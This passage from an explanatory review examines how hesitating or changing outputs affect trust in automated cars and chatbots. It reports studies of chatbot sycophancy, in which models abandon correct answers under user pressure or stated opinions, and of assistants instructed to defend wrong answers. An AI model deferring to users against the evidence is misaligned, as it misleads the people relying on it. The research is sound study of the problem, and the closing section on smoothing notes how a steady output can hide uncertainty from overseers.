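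Participants liked the sudden stop least and tended to rate it as unintelligent. They also liked the crawl significantly less than braking by hand. One wrote of the crawl, "There is no feeling of stopping because it moves forever." Someone at the curb can't feel the car's motion, so participants probably disliked the crawl because they had to wait a long time to find out whether the car would stop. During the crawl, the car braked early and smoothly without speeding up again, so even a car that isn't wavering can leave a pedestrian in doubt.

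People disagreed about whether a human or a computer was driving. After sudden stops, 22 answers leaned toward automated driving and 20 toward a human. Some people thought a human had braked for an imaginary pedestrian, while others thought a computer had recognized something too late. Their answers had almost no connection with how much they liked the car's behavior, but how intelligent the car seemed correlated with liking at 0.91.

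The participants worked for a carmaker and were told not to cross, so their ratings can't show whether any way of stopping would lead people to step out too early or wait too long. Bazilinskyy and colleagues also mention that people who recognize an automated car may step in front of it because they expect it to stop. A pedestrian can therefore dislike a car's hesitation and still rely too much on its caution.

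### What robotaxi incidents can show about trust

Robotaxis have brought these problems to public roads. Brown told the University of Copenhagen that self-driving cars in San Francisco once stopped in fog and blocked traffic, although fog is very common there. Waymo's taxis also stood still in the city's streets during the power cut of December 2025. Waymo's recall over school buses involved cars that stopped correctly but then moved off too soon, a mistake similar to the one that made the family jump back.

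Incident records are useful for finding faults like these, but they are poor evidence about trust. The recall filing gives the number of cars, citations and collisions, but not how parents, bus drivers or passengers felt about the cars before or afterwards, or whether their behavior around them changed. Minor hesitation is also unlikely to appear in such a record. A car that starts and stops twice at a four-way junction may break no rule and hit nothing, but the drivers who were there may still remember it.

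Researchers cannot tell from incidents alone whether hesitation is a sign that a collision is more likely. Even if a car hesitated before half of its collisions, it might hesitate just as often at junctions it crosses safely, so they also need records of uneventful trips.

Injury reports have a similar gap. If a test driver is hurt when a car brakes suddenly, investigators can establish the injury and perhaps the car's speed and how hard it braked. They may still not know whether the driver was watching closely because of earlier needless stops or had stopped watching because the car usually drove well. Either driver would need a better car, but the inattentive one might also need a different way of supervising it.

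A survey of riders could measure trust directly, but if it covers only current customers, it leaves out the people who lost the most trust. Suppose 1,000 people try a robotaxi and 200 of them have a hesitant ride. Half of those 200 never return, compared with a tenth of the other 800. A later survey of the 820 who still ride would include only 100 people who had a hesitant first ride, probably the ones who minded it least. If the passenger who got out and walked during the blackout never took another robotaxi, a survey of current customers would not include them either.

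## How often chatbots change their answers, and what a change reveals

Chatbots are easier to study than robotaxis because researchers can ask a chatbot the same question as often as they like and check every reply, but they can't repeat a robotaxi's trip through a junction in exactly the same traffic. A chatbot's answer may change after a user repeats the question, expresses doubt or argues for a different answer, and the change reveals something different in each case.

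### Repeating the question

When a user repeats a question, the chance of a different answer depends heavily on the question. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots the same 150 questions about respiratory health twice, about ten days apart. ChatGPT-5.5's two answers were clinically consistent for 94% of questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash's for 89% and Grok 4.1's for 85%. Contradictory advice was rare, at 0.7% to 3.3%. In *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling*, four chatbots were consistent across sessions on 93% to 95% of single-choice questions but only 72% to 84% of multiple-choice ones.

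Requests for a list produce much more variation. For *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) collected 60,000 responses from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to 200 such prompts. Two responses from the same chatbot to the same prompt named different first items 32% of the time. Much of this variation is probably harmless, since two board games can both be good recommendations.

A steady list can also be misleading. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala first every time, while Perplexity never mentioned it and always named the same three other sports. A user who repeated the question to only one of these chatbots would have found its answers very stable, with no hint that another chatbot answered differently.

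Variation matters more when someone treats the list as a finding. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, repeatedly asked models to pick out the main themes in a batch of customer feedback. They measured how much two lists differed with:

churn = 1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂)

M is the number of themes that match, and K₁ and K₂ are the lengths of the lists. With 1,000 comments, Claude Opus 4.8 had an average churn of 0.765. Two lists of five themes with that churn would share little more than one theme. A manager who ran the analysis once would see no sign that the themes would change on another run. Churn fell to 0.104 when the system worked from a stored set of categories. Bagal and colleagues measured only stability, however, so the steadier lists may not be more accurate.

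Some newer models still vary in their answers to problems with a definite solution. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) gave models 25 solvable engineering problems three times each. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 in every run. GPT-6 Sol solved 16 in every run and another eight in only some runs.

### Expressing doubt

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of how models respond when a user questions their answers. It tested ten models on seven sets of questions and challenged each answer in one of five ways. Models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17%. The wording of the challenge made a large difference. Models changed 27% of their answers after "Are you sure?" and 57% after "I don't think so, are you sure?" When the user claimed a PhD in linguistics, they changed 47%.

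In every model, wrong answers flipped more often than right ones. In nine of the ten models, though, they flipped at most about one and a half times as often, so a flip is a weak sign of error. GPT-4 had the highest ratio, at nearly three, because it dropped 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. But 88% of its first answers were right, so in 1,000 questions it would drop about 35 wrong answers and 92 right ones. Even with GPT-4, a user who saw a flip would usually have done better to keep the first answer.

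Those models are now old. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) tested four later ones on 200 reasoning and mathematics questions, following each answer with either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" The table shows how many right answers each model abandoned and how many wrong ones it corrected.

| | Right at first (of 200) | "Are you sure?": lost | "Are you sure?": corrected | "You are wrong!": lost | "You are wrong!": corrected |
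|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

GPT-5.2 lost more than half of its right answers after the milder challenge but far fewer after the blunt one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite. A user who had learned to interpret changes of answer from one of these models would have badly misread the other. After "Are you sure?", 72 of GPT-5.2's 78 changes between right and wrong were from right to wrong, while 7 of Gemini 3 Pro's 9 were from wrong to right.

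### Arguing for a wrong answer

Users can also put pressure on a model by giving reasons. *Who Flips?* tested the effect of reasons without any sign of social disapproval. Models first wrote arguments of one to ten sentences for wrong options in exam questions. In a new conversation, a model answered one of these questions, and if it was right, it received an argument for a wrong option and answered again.

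Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, had the highest flip rate, at 97.3%, and Qwen3.5-35B had the lowest, at 17.5%. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4% of its right answers. Longer arguments made little difference on average. Telling a model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session raised the flip rate by 7 percentage points on average, and by 19 for Qwen3.5-4B, although the argument was the same.

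These rates are probably higher than most users would see, because the researchers turned off the models' reasoning modes and each argument was meant to make a wrong option look right. They also challenged only right answers, so every flip was a mistake. The experiment shows how easily a model gives up a right answer, but not whether it gives up wrong ones even more easily.

### Uncertainty or deference

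A chatbot may change its answer because it was almost as likely to give a different one the first time. It may also do so because of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tried to separate these two causes. They asked seven models each question 50 or 100 times to see whether the answer varied, then suggested a new, wrong option. On four sets of medical and business questions, the models adopted the suggestion, on average, in 10% to 29% of cases where their repeated answers had all been the same, and in 30% to 40% of cases where those answers had varied. The gap depended on the subject. In economics, GPT-5.4 adopted the suggestion in 5% of cases where its answers had been the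 same and 22% where they had varied, but in medical diagnosis the rates were 17% and 18%.

A model whose answers vary might have changed its answer anyway, with no suggestion from the user. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, dealt with this by giving every test a matched control. They took a conversation containing a question and the model's answer, added one line from the user, and asked for a final answer. For the control, they deleted the user's line and kept everything else exactly the same. The effect of the line is then:

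effect = flip rate with the line − flip rate without it

Huang and Zhang ran 762,018 replays with eleven models. Some of the lines they added stated an opinion, such as being "fairly confident" that the opposite answer was right. Others disputed the answer without offering another, as "Are you sure?" does. If an answer changes in 30% of replays with a line and 5% without it, the line's effect is 25 percentage points.

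Most of the questions asked whether someone's action in a short story was morally wrong or acceptable. To see how settled a model's verdict was, Huang and Zhang drew 21 separate answers to each question and calculated:

u = 1 − |2p − 1|

Here p is the share of answers on one side. If all 21 agree, p is 1 and u is 0. If they split 17 to 4, p is 0.81 and u is 0.38. If they split 11 to 10, p is 0.52 and u is 0.95, which is about as close to the model's boundary between the two verdicts as 21 answers can get. u is the same whichever side has the majority, as in the formula for switching near a threshold.

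Pressure had much more effect near the boundary. Across ten models, a fairly confident opinion moved verdicts with u of at least 0.35 about 40 points more than it moved verdicts that had never varied. For a mild dispute, the difference was about 37 points. A flip is therefore some evidence that the model's verdict was unsettled. Huang and Zhang did not treat any of the moral verdicts as correct, so a flip isn't evidence that the first verdict was wrong.

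But most questions were far from the boundary. Claude Sonnet 5 had only ten near it, and on those a fairly confident opinion had an effect of 92 points. The effect was 17.5 points on questions where all 21 of its answers had agreed, but there were so many of these that they accounted for about 60% of the total effect. The share was 53% for GPT-5 mini and 60% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the two other models that opinions moved most. So if one of these models gives way to a user's opinion, its verdict may well have looked completely settled beforehand. It may not have been, though, because a model that gives the other verdict up to 13% of the time could still produce 21 matching answers.

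In one example, a man pours water on an open wound to remove bacteria. Claude Sonnet 5 called this acceptable in all 21 answers, and again when the researchers asked for a final answer with no comment from the user. When the user said they were fairly confident it was wrong, but gave no reason, the model called it wrong. The new verdict therefore looks like deference.

A model that changes its answer when a user states an opinion may hold firm when a user disputes the answer. GPT-5 mini moved by 38 points after a fairly confident opinion and 5 after a mild dispute, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 13 after the opinion and 22 after the dispute. Across the ten models, rankings under opinions were almost unrelated to rankings under disputes, so a single flip rate is a poor guide to how a model will respond to a particular user. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra barely moved under either. In 24,000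 replays of its usual verdicts, GPT-6 Astra changed two, both after "Are you sure?" Such rare flips may be useful, but there are too few to tell.

### When pressure leads to a correction

Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models arithmetic problems, which have right answers. Each problem described a small program that changes two numbers in every round, and the model had to say whether one of them would end up above or below some value. When the user stated an opinion, it was always the opposite of the model's first answer, so the user was right whenever the model had been wrong.

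A model's wrong answers are often ones it rarely gives, and when asked again, it tends to return to its usual answer. After adjusting for this, Huang and Zhang found that a fairly confident opinion changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong answers 51 points more often than its right ones. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the same opinion changed right answers about 16 points more often than wrong ones.

Written calculations may help explain the difference. Without pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out a new calculation in 15% of replies. Under most of the polite challenges, it did so in 70% to 91% of replies, and 85% to 94% of those ended on the right side. Claude Haiku 4.5 often switched without written work. After a fairly confident opinion, it switched in 98% of the replies that contained no written work.

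In one of these, the true value after 54 rounds was 87, and the question was whether it was larger or smaller than 93.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 first calculated 93 and correctly answered "smaller". When the user disagreed, it said it would recalculate more carefully, which could easily reassure a user. It then showed only the last round, arrived at 94 and switched to "larger".

It therefore helps to check that a reply includes a new calculation and carries it through to the end. When models recalculated from scratch, the rounds they wrote out were correct in over 98% of replies. Most mistakes came after those rounds, when models stopped partway and stated a final value without working it out.

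Written-out work can also make a chatbot less likely to correct a wrong answer. Huang and Zhang inserted a full calculation with one error into Claude Sonnet 4.6's side of the conversation. The model corrected the result in 57% of replies after a mild dispute and in 38% after "Are you sure?" Those rates were 29 and 41 percentage points higher when the conversation contained only the wrong value and verdict. The model abandoned correct calculations much less often, in 6% of replies after a mild dispute and 4% after "Are you sure?"

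### Using disagreement to detect errors

Asking a question again in a new conversation removes the pressure to agree. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turn repeated asking into an automatic test for confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a similar but incorrect one, KRAS G12D.

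Their method draws ten answers to a question, then has a language model group those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. The semantic entropy is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If all ten answers agree, H is 0. If six give one variant and four the other, it is 0.97 bits. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example with five samples from a very small model, which answered D, A, B, D and C. That makes four groups and an entropy of 1.92 bits. The right answer was B, which came up only once. High entropy can tell a user to check an answer, but a majority vote would have picked the wrong one here.

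Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. It scored a wrong answer higher than a right one 79% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and about 69% for an entropy measure that ignored meaning. The method requires some judgment about which differences between answers count. It once flagged an answer as unreliable because some samples gave a full date and others only the year.

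A chatbot user normally sees only one answer, so the test requires someone to pay for extra samples and show the user the result. Like any method that repeats the question, it also misses mistakes that a model makes every time, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this limitation by separating errors that varied over 15 samples from errors that never did. The table shows how often semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer above a right one, and includes a result from *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which used questions about common misconceptions.

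| Errors | Correct ranking |
|---|---|
| All errors (Farquhar and colleagues) | 79% |
| Common misconceptions (*The Confidence Manifold*) | 58% |
| Errors that varied (Tan and colleagues) | 82–92% |
| Errors repeated every time (Tan and colleagues) | 36–54% |

The last row is partly true by definition. A wrong answer that never varies has an entropy of about zero, and no right answer can score much lower. Many right answers score higher, so the method can do worse than chance.

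Models repeat wrong answers often enough to matter. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some sets of questions, nearly half of the answers a model gave every time were wrong, similar to Ding's result for GPT-4.1 on hard science questions. Software agents can also repeat their errors. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) tested four of them repeatedly on 50 programming tasks. GPT-5 was consistent but wrong on 19, and on tasks like these, agents tended to produce the same wrong fix each time.

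Larger models don't seem to solve this. Tan and colleagues compared nine models of different sizes and found that the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many that didn't. Suppose a small model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 60 of those errors vary. A larger model that makes only 20 errors that vary, but the same 40 that don't, is more accurate, at 94% instead of 90%. But asking it again can expose only a third of its errors, down from 60%, so users get less warning of the errors that remain.

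A second model can catch some repeated errors, because models tend not to share them. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made repeated errors. When Tan and colleagues added information from inside a second model to their best detector, it got better at finding repeated errors in all four models they tested. Users can try a rough version of this check by asking another chatbot the same question, which works best when the question has one right answer. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that different chatbots often disagree on open-ended questions, so disagreement on those is a poor sign of error.

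*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) instead measures disagreement among several adapted versions of one model. This disagreement detected errors best on three sets of open-ended questions with Google's Gemma model, but another measure did better with Qwen. Semantic entropy was close to chance at detecting errors on questions with four options.

Another approach is to train models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain, so that more errors show up as disagreement between runs. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses this approach because about 12% of the false answers from a small Llama model were identical in all ten runs. The extra variation helps only if it appears mainly in wrong answers.

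## How users respond to answers that change or conflict

Disagreement between a chatbot's answers can expose some of its errors, but this helps users only if they reject more of the wrong answers without rejecting too many of the right ones. Few experiments measure how often users reject each kind. Some record how much people trusted the chatbot but not how well they did on the task, and others test only their reactions to wrong answers.

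### Contradictions within an answer

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard factual questions each, along with answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants did not find out which. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

Kim and colleagues used ChatGPT to write the explanations, and three of the twelve that supported wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two-thirds, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't (p = 0.002). Their accuracy was therefore 30.3% with the contradictory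 explanations and 16.7% with the others.

None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment didn't test whether contradictions would also make people reject right answers more often. If they would, the contradictions might have made people more suspicious without making them better at spotting errors. The contradictions also occurred on only three questions, and the wrong answers to those questions may have been less believable even without the contradictions.

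Some contradictions, such as the one in the figures for Brazil, also gave people enough information to work out the right answer. Another explanation said that skin contains more water than lungs, but gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. A chatbot that simply changes "yes" to "no" gives users no such clues. Even with such clues, participants followed the self-contradictory answers about seven times in ten.

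Participants relied more on right answers and less on wrong ones when the answers included links to sources. When there was no explanation, adding links raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources. A conflict with a source is more useful to a user than a contradiction within the answer, because the source is usually more reliable. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link.

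### Several answers at once

Lee, Son and colleagues (*One vs. Many*, 2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants then read one, two or three AI-written passages that named either the United Kingdom (the correct answer) or Germany. Afterwards they rated the AI's ability and answered three comprehension questions, one of which asked for the country again.

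Conflicting passages lowered ratings of the AI by 0.16 standard deviations and raised comprehension scores by 0.13. These estimates adjust for other differences, such as how many of the passages were right. Without the adjustment, people who read conflicting passages scored about the same as people whose passages agreed. The gain in comprehension was significant with two passages but not with three. Lee and colleagues suggest that people given three passages may have skimmed them. Many also chose the answer that most of the passages gave, including one who said, "I was confident because Germany came out twice out of the three passages."

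The researchers also counted how often people switched from their first answer to the AI's. When three passages conflicted, the researchers treated the answer that appeared twice as the AI's. The table combines the results for people whose first answer was wrong when the AI was right, or right when the AI was wrong.

| | Switched to the AI's right answer | Switched to the AI's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
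| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Three passages, two against one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Relative AI reliance fell from 95% to 71%, while relative self-reliance rose from 5% to 31%. People became more suspicious of right and wrong answers by about the same amount, although the groups are too small to rule out a difference.

Whether such suspicion helps depends on who tends to be right when the person and the AI disagree. If the AI were right in 70 of 100 disagreements and the person in the other 30, then at the rates in the table, people would end up with 68 right answers when the passages agreed and 59 when they conflicted. If each were right in 50, the totals would be 50 and 51. The extra suspicion helps only when the person is right in about half of the disagreements or more. That may sometimes be the case, because a model's answers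 tend to conflict more often when it is wrong.

Lee and colleagues recommend showing one answer if a model is more than 90% accurate and two if it is less accurate. The case for two answers is weaker than it looks because it comes from one question. The researchers also couldn't measure switching for people who saw two conflicting passages, because neither answer had a majority.

Seeing many answers may affect people in opposite ways. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people, nearly all graduate students, answers GPT-4 had given to the same question. Each person saw a single answer, a set of ten, and a set of ten with similar sentences highlighted. They found no significant effect on trust, mental workload or how human the model seemed, but with 19 people divided among four questions, the study could easily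 have missed an effect.

In interviews, one participant said a single answer was easier to trust, but several different answers suggested the model "has no idea what it's talking about." Another thought the varied answers showed how much the model knew. Reactions like these could cancel out in an average trust score, so a null result doesn't mean nobody's trust changed.

Agreement between the answers reassured people. One participant said that if the main answer was always the same, they "wouldn't even check Google." This could be risky. In a logic puzzle from the study, Keira is the oldest child in her family and Clarissa is the youngest in hers, and the question is which woman has an elder brother. Eight of the ten answers in one set began by naming Keira, who can't have an elder brother because she is the oldest. Only two began with Clarissa, the right answer, so a user who counted the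 opening statements would have been misled.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a more selective way to show users conflicting answers. An assistant based on Llama 3.1 showed an argument for a different answer when the user's trust score was above 8, and an argument for its own answer when the score was below 5. Over-reliance at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%, and under-reliance at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%.

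The assistant took the opposing argument from ten sampled answers, so it could show an opposing argument only if the samples disagreed. Users therefore saw a conflict mainly when the model was more likely to be wrong. But the two figures come from different levels of trust, and they don't show whether users with high trust also rejected more right answers.

### Changes in style

People may also lose trust when only the style of the answers varies. In *User Perceptions of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning* (2026), 31 graduate students did verbal reasoning exercises with help from a chatbot that a person secretly controlled. Some replies had a standard style, and others were long, unstructured or ambiguous. Students who noticed more inconsistency reported more damage to their trust (ρ = 0.617) and a worse effect on their learning (ρ = 0.499). Neither of these reported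 effects was correlated with how many exercises the students got right.

A change from tidy paragraphs to a rambling reply is weak evidence that the content is wrong, so much of this distrust was probably misplaced. But the correlation doesn't show that inconsistency caused the distrust, because students who already distrusted the chatbot may have been quicker to notice its inconsistencies. With only 31 students, the study could also have missed a modest link between trust and accuracy.

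### Assistants that are consistently wrong

If people lose trust over harmless variation, they may also rely too much on a system that is consistently wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice an assistant's poor track record. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each.

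The researchers told the assistant which option to defend. In the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others received no feedback.

In the first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about, and the assistant was right about half the time. In the third, with 420 students, the fifth question was one the participant had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, so the assistant was always wrong. About half of these 420 students had conversations with the assistant, while the others saw only a one-line hint. The table shows how often participants adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

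| Assistant's record | Unsure, with feedback | Unsure, no feedback | Confident and right, with feedback | Confident and right, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | not tested | not tested |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference to how often people followed it. People who were unsure of their answer followed an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row as often as one that had been right four times. Confident people followed the assistant with the bad record slightly more often, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.35).

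Participants' ratings were a little more sensitive to the assistant's accuracy. In the second experiment, participants without feedback rated how often the assistant had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.0 for the assistant that was always right, and 4.0 for both the one that was wrong half the time and the one that was always wrong. So they had some sense that something was wrong, but did not distinguish between the last two. In the first experiment, even participants who received feedback adopted the always-wrong assistant's answer 61% of the time, though they rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7.

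People resisted some individual errors. When the assistant disagreed with them in the first four conversations of the second experiment, they adopted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. But this resistance did not carry over to the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answers, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. They treated each sign of a general problem as a separate case, which is the opposite of seeing a car hesitate at one junction and then distrusting it everywhere.

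Feedback made people better at judging the assistant overall (calibration, in Lee and See's terms), but not necessarily at judging its individual answers (resolution). In the fifth conversation of the first experiment, participants adopted its answer 82% of the time when it was wrong and 76% when it was right, a difference that could be chance. Their accuracy on that question was 51% beforehand and 47% afterwards. In the third experiment, an assistant with a perfect record persuaded 67% of the people who had received feedback to abandon a right answer they had been almost certain about.

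People also relied on the assistant before it had a track record. In the fourth experiment, which compared GPT-5 with human advisers, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation, while human advisers persuaded 50%. People who start with this much reliance lose it only if they discover the system's errors. Without feedback, they have to discover them through contradictions, changed answers or their own knowledge. If the answers never change or conflict, people have only their own knowledge to go on, and they often consult chatbots about things they don't know.

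The experiments did not compare steady assistants with wavering ones, so they can't show how much of this reliance came from steadiness. The assistants also argued as persuasively as they could for answers the researchers had chosen, whereas most chatbot errors are unintentional. Participants had only five short conversations in one sitting and earned no extra money for being right. They might learn more about an assistant they used for months.

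### Revised forecasts

Revising an answer can reduce trust in an adviser even when the new answer is better. *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020) describes a case from Washington State in October 2016. Forecasters had warned of historic winds on a Saturday. By late Friday an extreme storm looked less likely, but they didn't immediately downgrade the public forecast. Saturday was merely windy, and critics across the country called the forecast a gross exaggeration.

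In the first of three experiments, Burgeno and Joslyn had students advise schools on whether to close for snow, a task much like the one Short used later. Students saw a forecast on Monday and another on Tuesday, both for Wednesday, then made their decision and learned how much snow had fallen. They did this 24 times, with forecasts from four fictional providers. Two providers always repeated Monday's forecast on Tuesday, and the other two always changed it by an inch or two.

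The 363 students in the analysis rated their trust on a six-point scale after each outcome. Trust averaged 3.21 for consistent forecasts and 3.07 for inconsistent ones (d = 0.24). The accuracy of Tuesday's forecast mattered much more, with averages of 3.35 for accurate forecasts and 2.93 for inaccurate ones (d = 0.79). Inconsistency reduced trust significantly only when the final forecast was accurate. The revisions in those cases were larger, at 2 inches instead of 1, which may explain the difference.

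The study made revised and unchanged forecasts equally accurate, so a revision was no reason to expect an error. The students who trusted revised forecasts less did not get better at telling good forecasts from bad. Weather forecasts normally improve as the day approaches, so people outside the laboratory have even less reason to distrust a forecaster for revising one.

Burgeno and Joslyn conclude that forecasters shouldn't sacrifice accuracy for consistency. Their averages suggest that revising a forecast to make it more accurate may still lower trust. A revision lowers trust by 0.14 points, and turning a wrong forecast into a right one raises it by 0.42. A revision would therefore increase trust only if it raised the chance of being right by more than about 33 percentage points, for example from 50% to over 83%. A smaller improvement is still worth publishing, because it helps people decide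 whether to close a school.

These findings apply best to chatbots that revise an answer because they have new information, since students could reasonably assume that Tuesday's forecast used newer measurements than Monday's. The findings may not apply when a chatbot changes its answer after a user just asks "Are you sure?"

### Chatbots that correct themselves

A chatbot may lose less trust if it admits its own mistake. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted for about 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot called Drew. During a conversation about health, Drew made a false claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Participants later received a correction from Drew, a webpage or a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

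Corrections from Drew itself, Dr. Kerry and the webpage reduced belief in the false claim about equally. But people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.79 when Dr. Kerry corrected it (d = 0.61) and 4.76 when the webpage did (d = 0.64). Ratings of Drew's expertise followed the same pattern. One participant said Drew seemed more honest because it was willing to check and correct its own statements.

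Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction repaired the error without damaging Drew's credibility. Their design can't quite show this, because participants did not rate Drew's credibility before the correction and the study had no group in which Drew made no mistake. Self-correction may have damaged trust less than the alternatives but still reduced it.

Some of the extra trust may be deserved, since a chatbot that finds its own errors is more useful than one that relies on others to find them. However, Drew's correction was always right. In the arithmetic example from Huang and Zhang's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 also promised to recalculate more carefully but replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Researchers would have to include both good and bad corrections to learn whether people can tell them apart.

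People who felt a stronger connection with the chatbot Drew changed their beliefs more when Drew corrected itself, but not when the correction came from elsewhere. This was helpful because Drew was correcting a false statement, but if it had "corrected" a true one, these people might have been the most easily misled.

### Reversals within a conversation

Few studies test how users respond when a chatbot repeatedly reverses its answer in one conversation. In the experiments above, people saw contradictory statements together, several answers at once, or a single revision or correction. A user who keeps asking "Are you sure?" may instead see an answer change from A to B and back to A. It is unclear whether that user would trust the last answer, return to their own answer, or look elsewhere.

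In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people used ChatGPT freely to answer three questions each. One participant was trying to find out whether Tesla's first car came out before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant noticed the discrepancy, checked individual facts over three more rounds and reached the right answer.

Participants repeated the same tasks with follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. They corrected a wrong answer in only 3 of 47 tasks, and in two of those ChatGPT had switched to the right answer. Yet their confidence rose in 19 tasks and fell in 8. One reason they gave for feeling more confident was that ChatGPT had repeated the same answer.

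The conversations that Jones and colleagues collected contain a clearer test of whether a change of position can help users. The AI assistants gave up the answer they were supposed to defend in 8.0% of conversations in which it was wrong, but in only 1 of 1,467 in which it was right. They therefore gave up wrong answers more than 100 times as often as right ones, far above the ratio of almost 25 that would justify overriding a system that is right 99% of the time.

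People seem to have responded well. When the assistant disagreed with them and then gave up its position, they adopted its original answer only 8% of the time, compared with 71% when it kept its position. Assistants gave up more often when people resisted, so some of these people would have kept their own answer anyway.

Ordinary answer flips are much weaker signs of error than these. These assistants had been told to defend wrong answers and could often have given the right ones if asked, so they often had a correct answer to switch to. Almost half of the cases also came from one question, about a sourdough starter that doubles every day, where the wrong answer was especially hard to defend. In about a fifth of cases, the assistant abandoned its position in its first message, so the user never saw a reversal.

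All of these cases involved GPT-4.5. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 did not give up its position in any of 702 conversations. The researchers had removed the questions on which assistants gave up most often, but on the remaining questions, GPT-4.5 had still given up in 4.6% of the conversations in which it was defending a wrong answer. Because GPT-5 never gave up, users who were right had one less way to find out.

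## How smoothing works and what it can hide from overseers

A system can also look steady because its designers have smoothed its behavior, so that its output varies less than its internal estimates. Some smoothing methods make a system more accurate, but others only remove signs of uncertainty that an overseer could have used.

### Two thresholds instead of one

A thermostat that turned a heater on below 20 °C and off above it would keep switching it as the temperature hovered around 20 °C. Most thermostats avoid this by turning the heater on at, say, 19 °C and off at 21 °C. Engineers call this hysteresis.

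A self-driving car can use the same method to decide whether to cross a junction. Suppose its software scores each gap in traffic from 0 to 1, and the car goes when the score is above 0.50. Suppose also that the true score is 0.50, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Half the readings fall on each side of the threshold, so the decision reverses at half of all updates.

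Now suppose the software switches to "go" only when the score rises above 0.60 and back to "stop" only when it falls below 0.40. Each threshold is two standard deviations from the true score, and an error that large in a given direction occurs only about 2% of the time. At ten updates a second, the decision reverses about once every four seconds instead of five times a second. With thresholds of 0.65 and 0.35, it reverses about once every 74 seconds.

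The drawback is that the car can be slow to go. If the true score rises to 0.55, the car should go, and 84% of readings would exceed a single threshold of 0.50. But only 16% exceed 0.60, so the car takes about six updates on average to switch. A more precise sensor lengthens the delay. With a standard deviation of 0.01, readings would almost never exceed 0.60, and the car could wait indefinitely at a gap that its software correctly scores as good enough.

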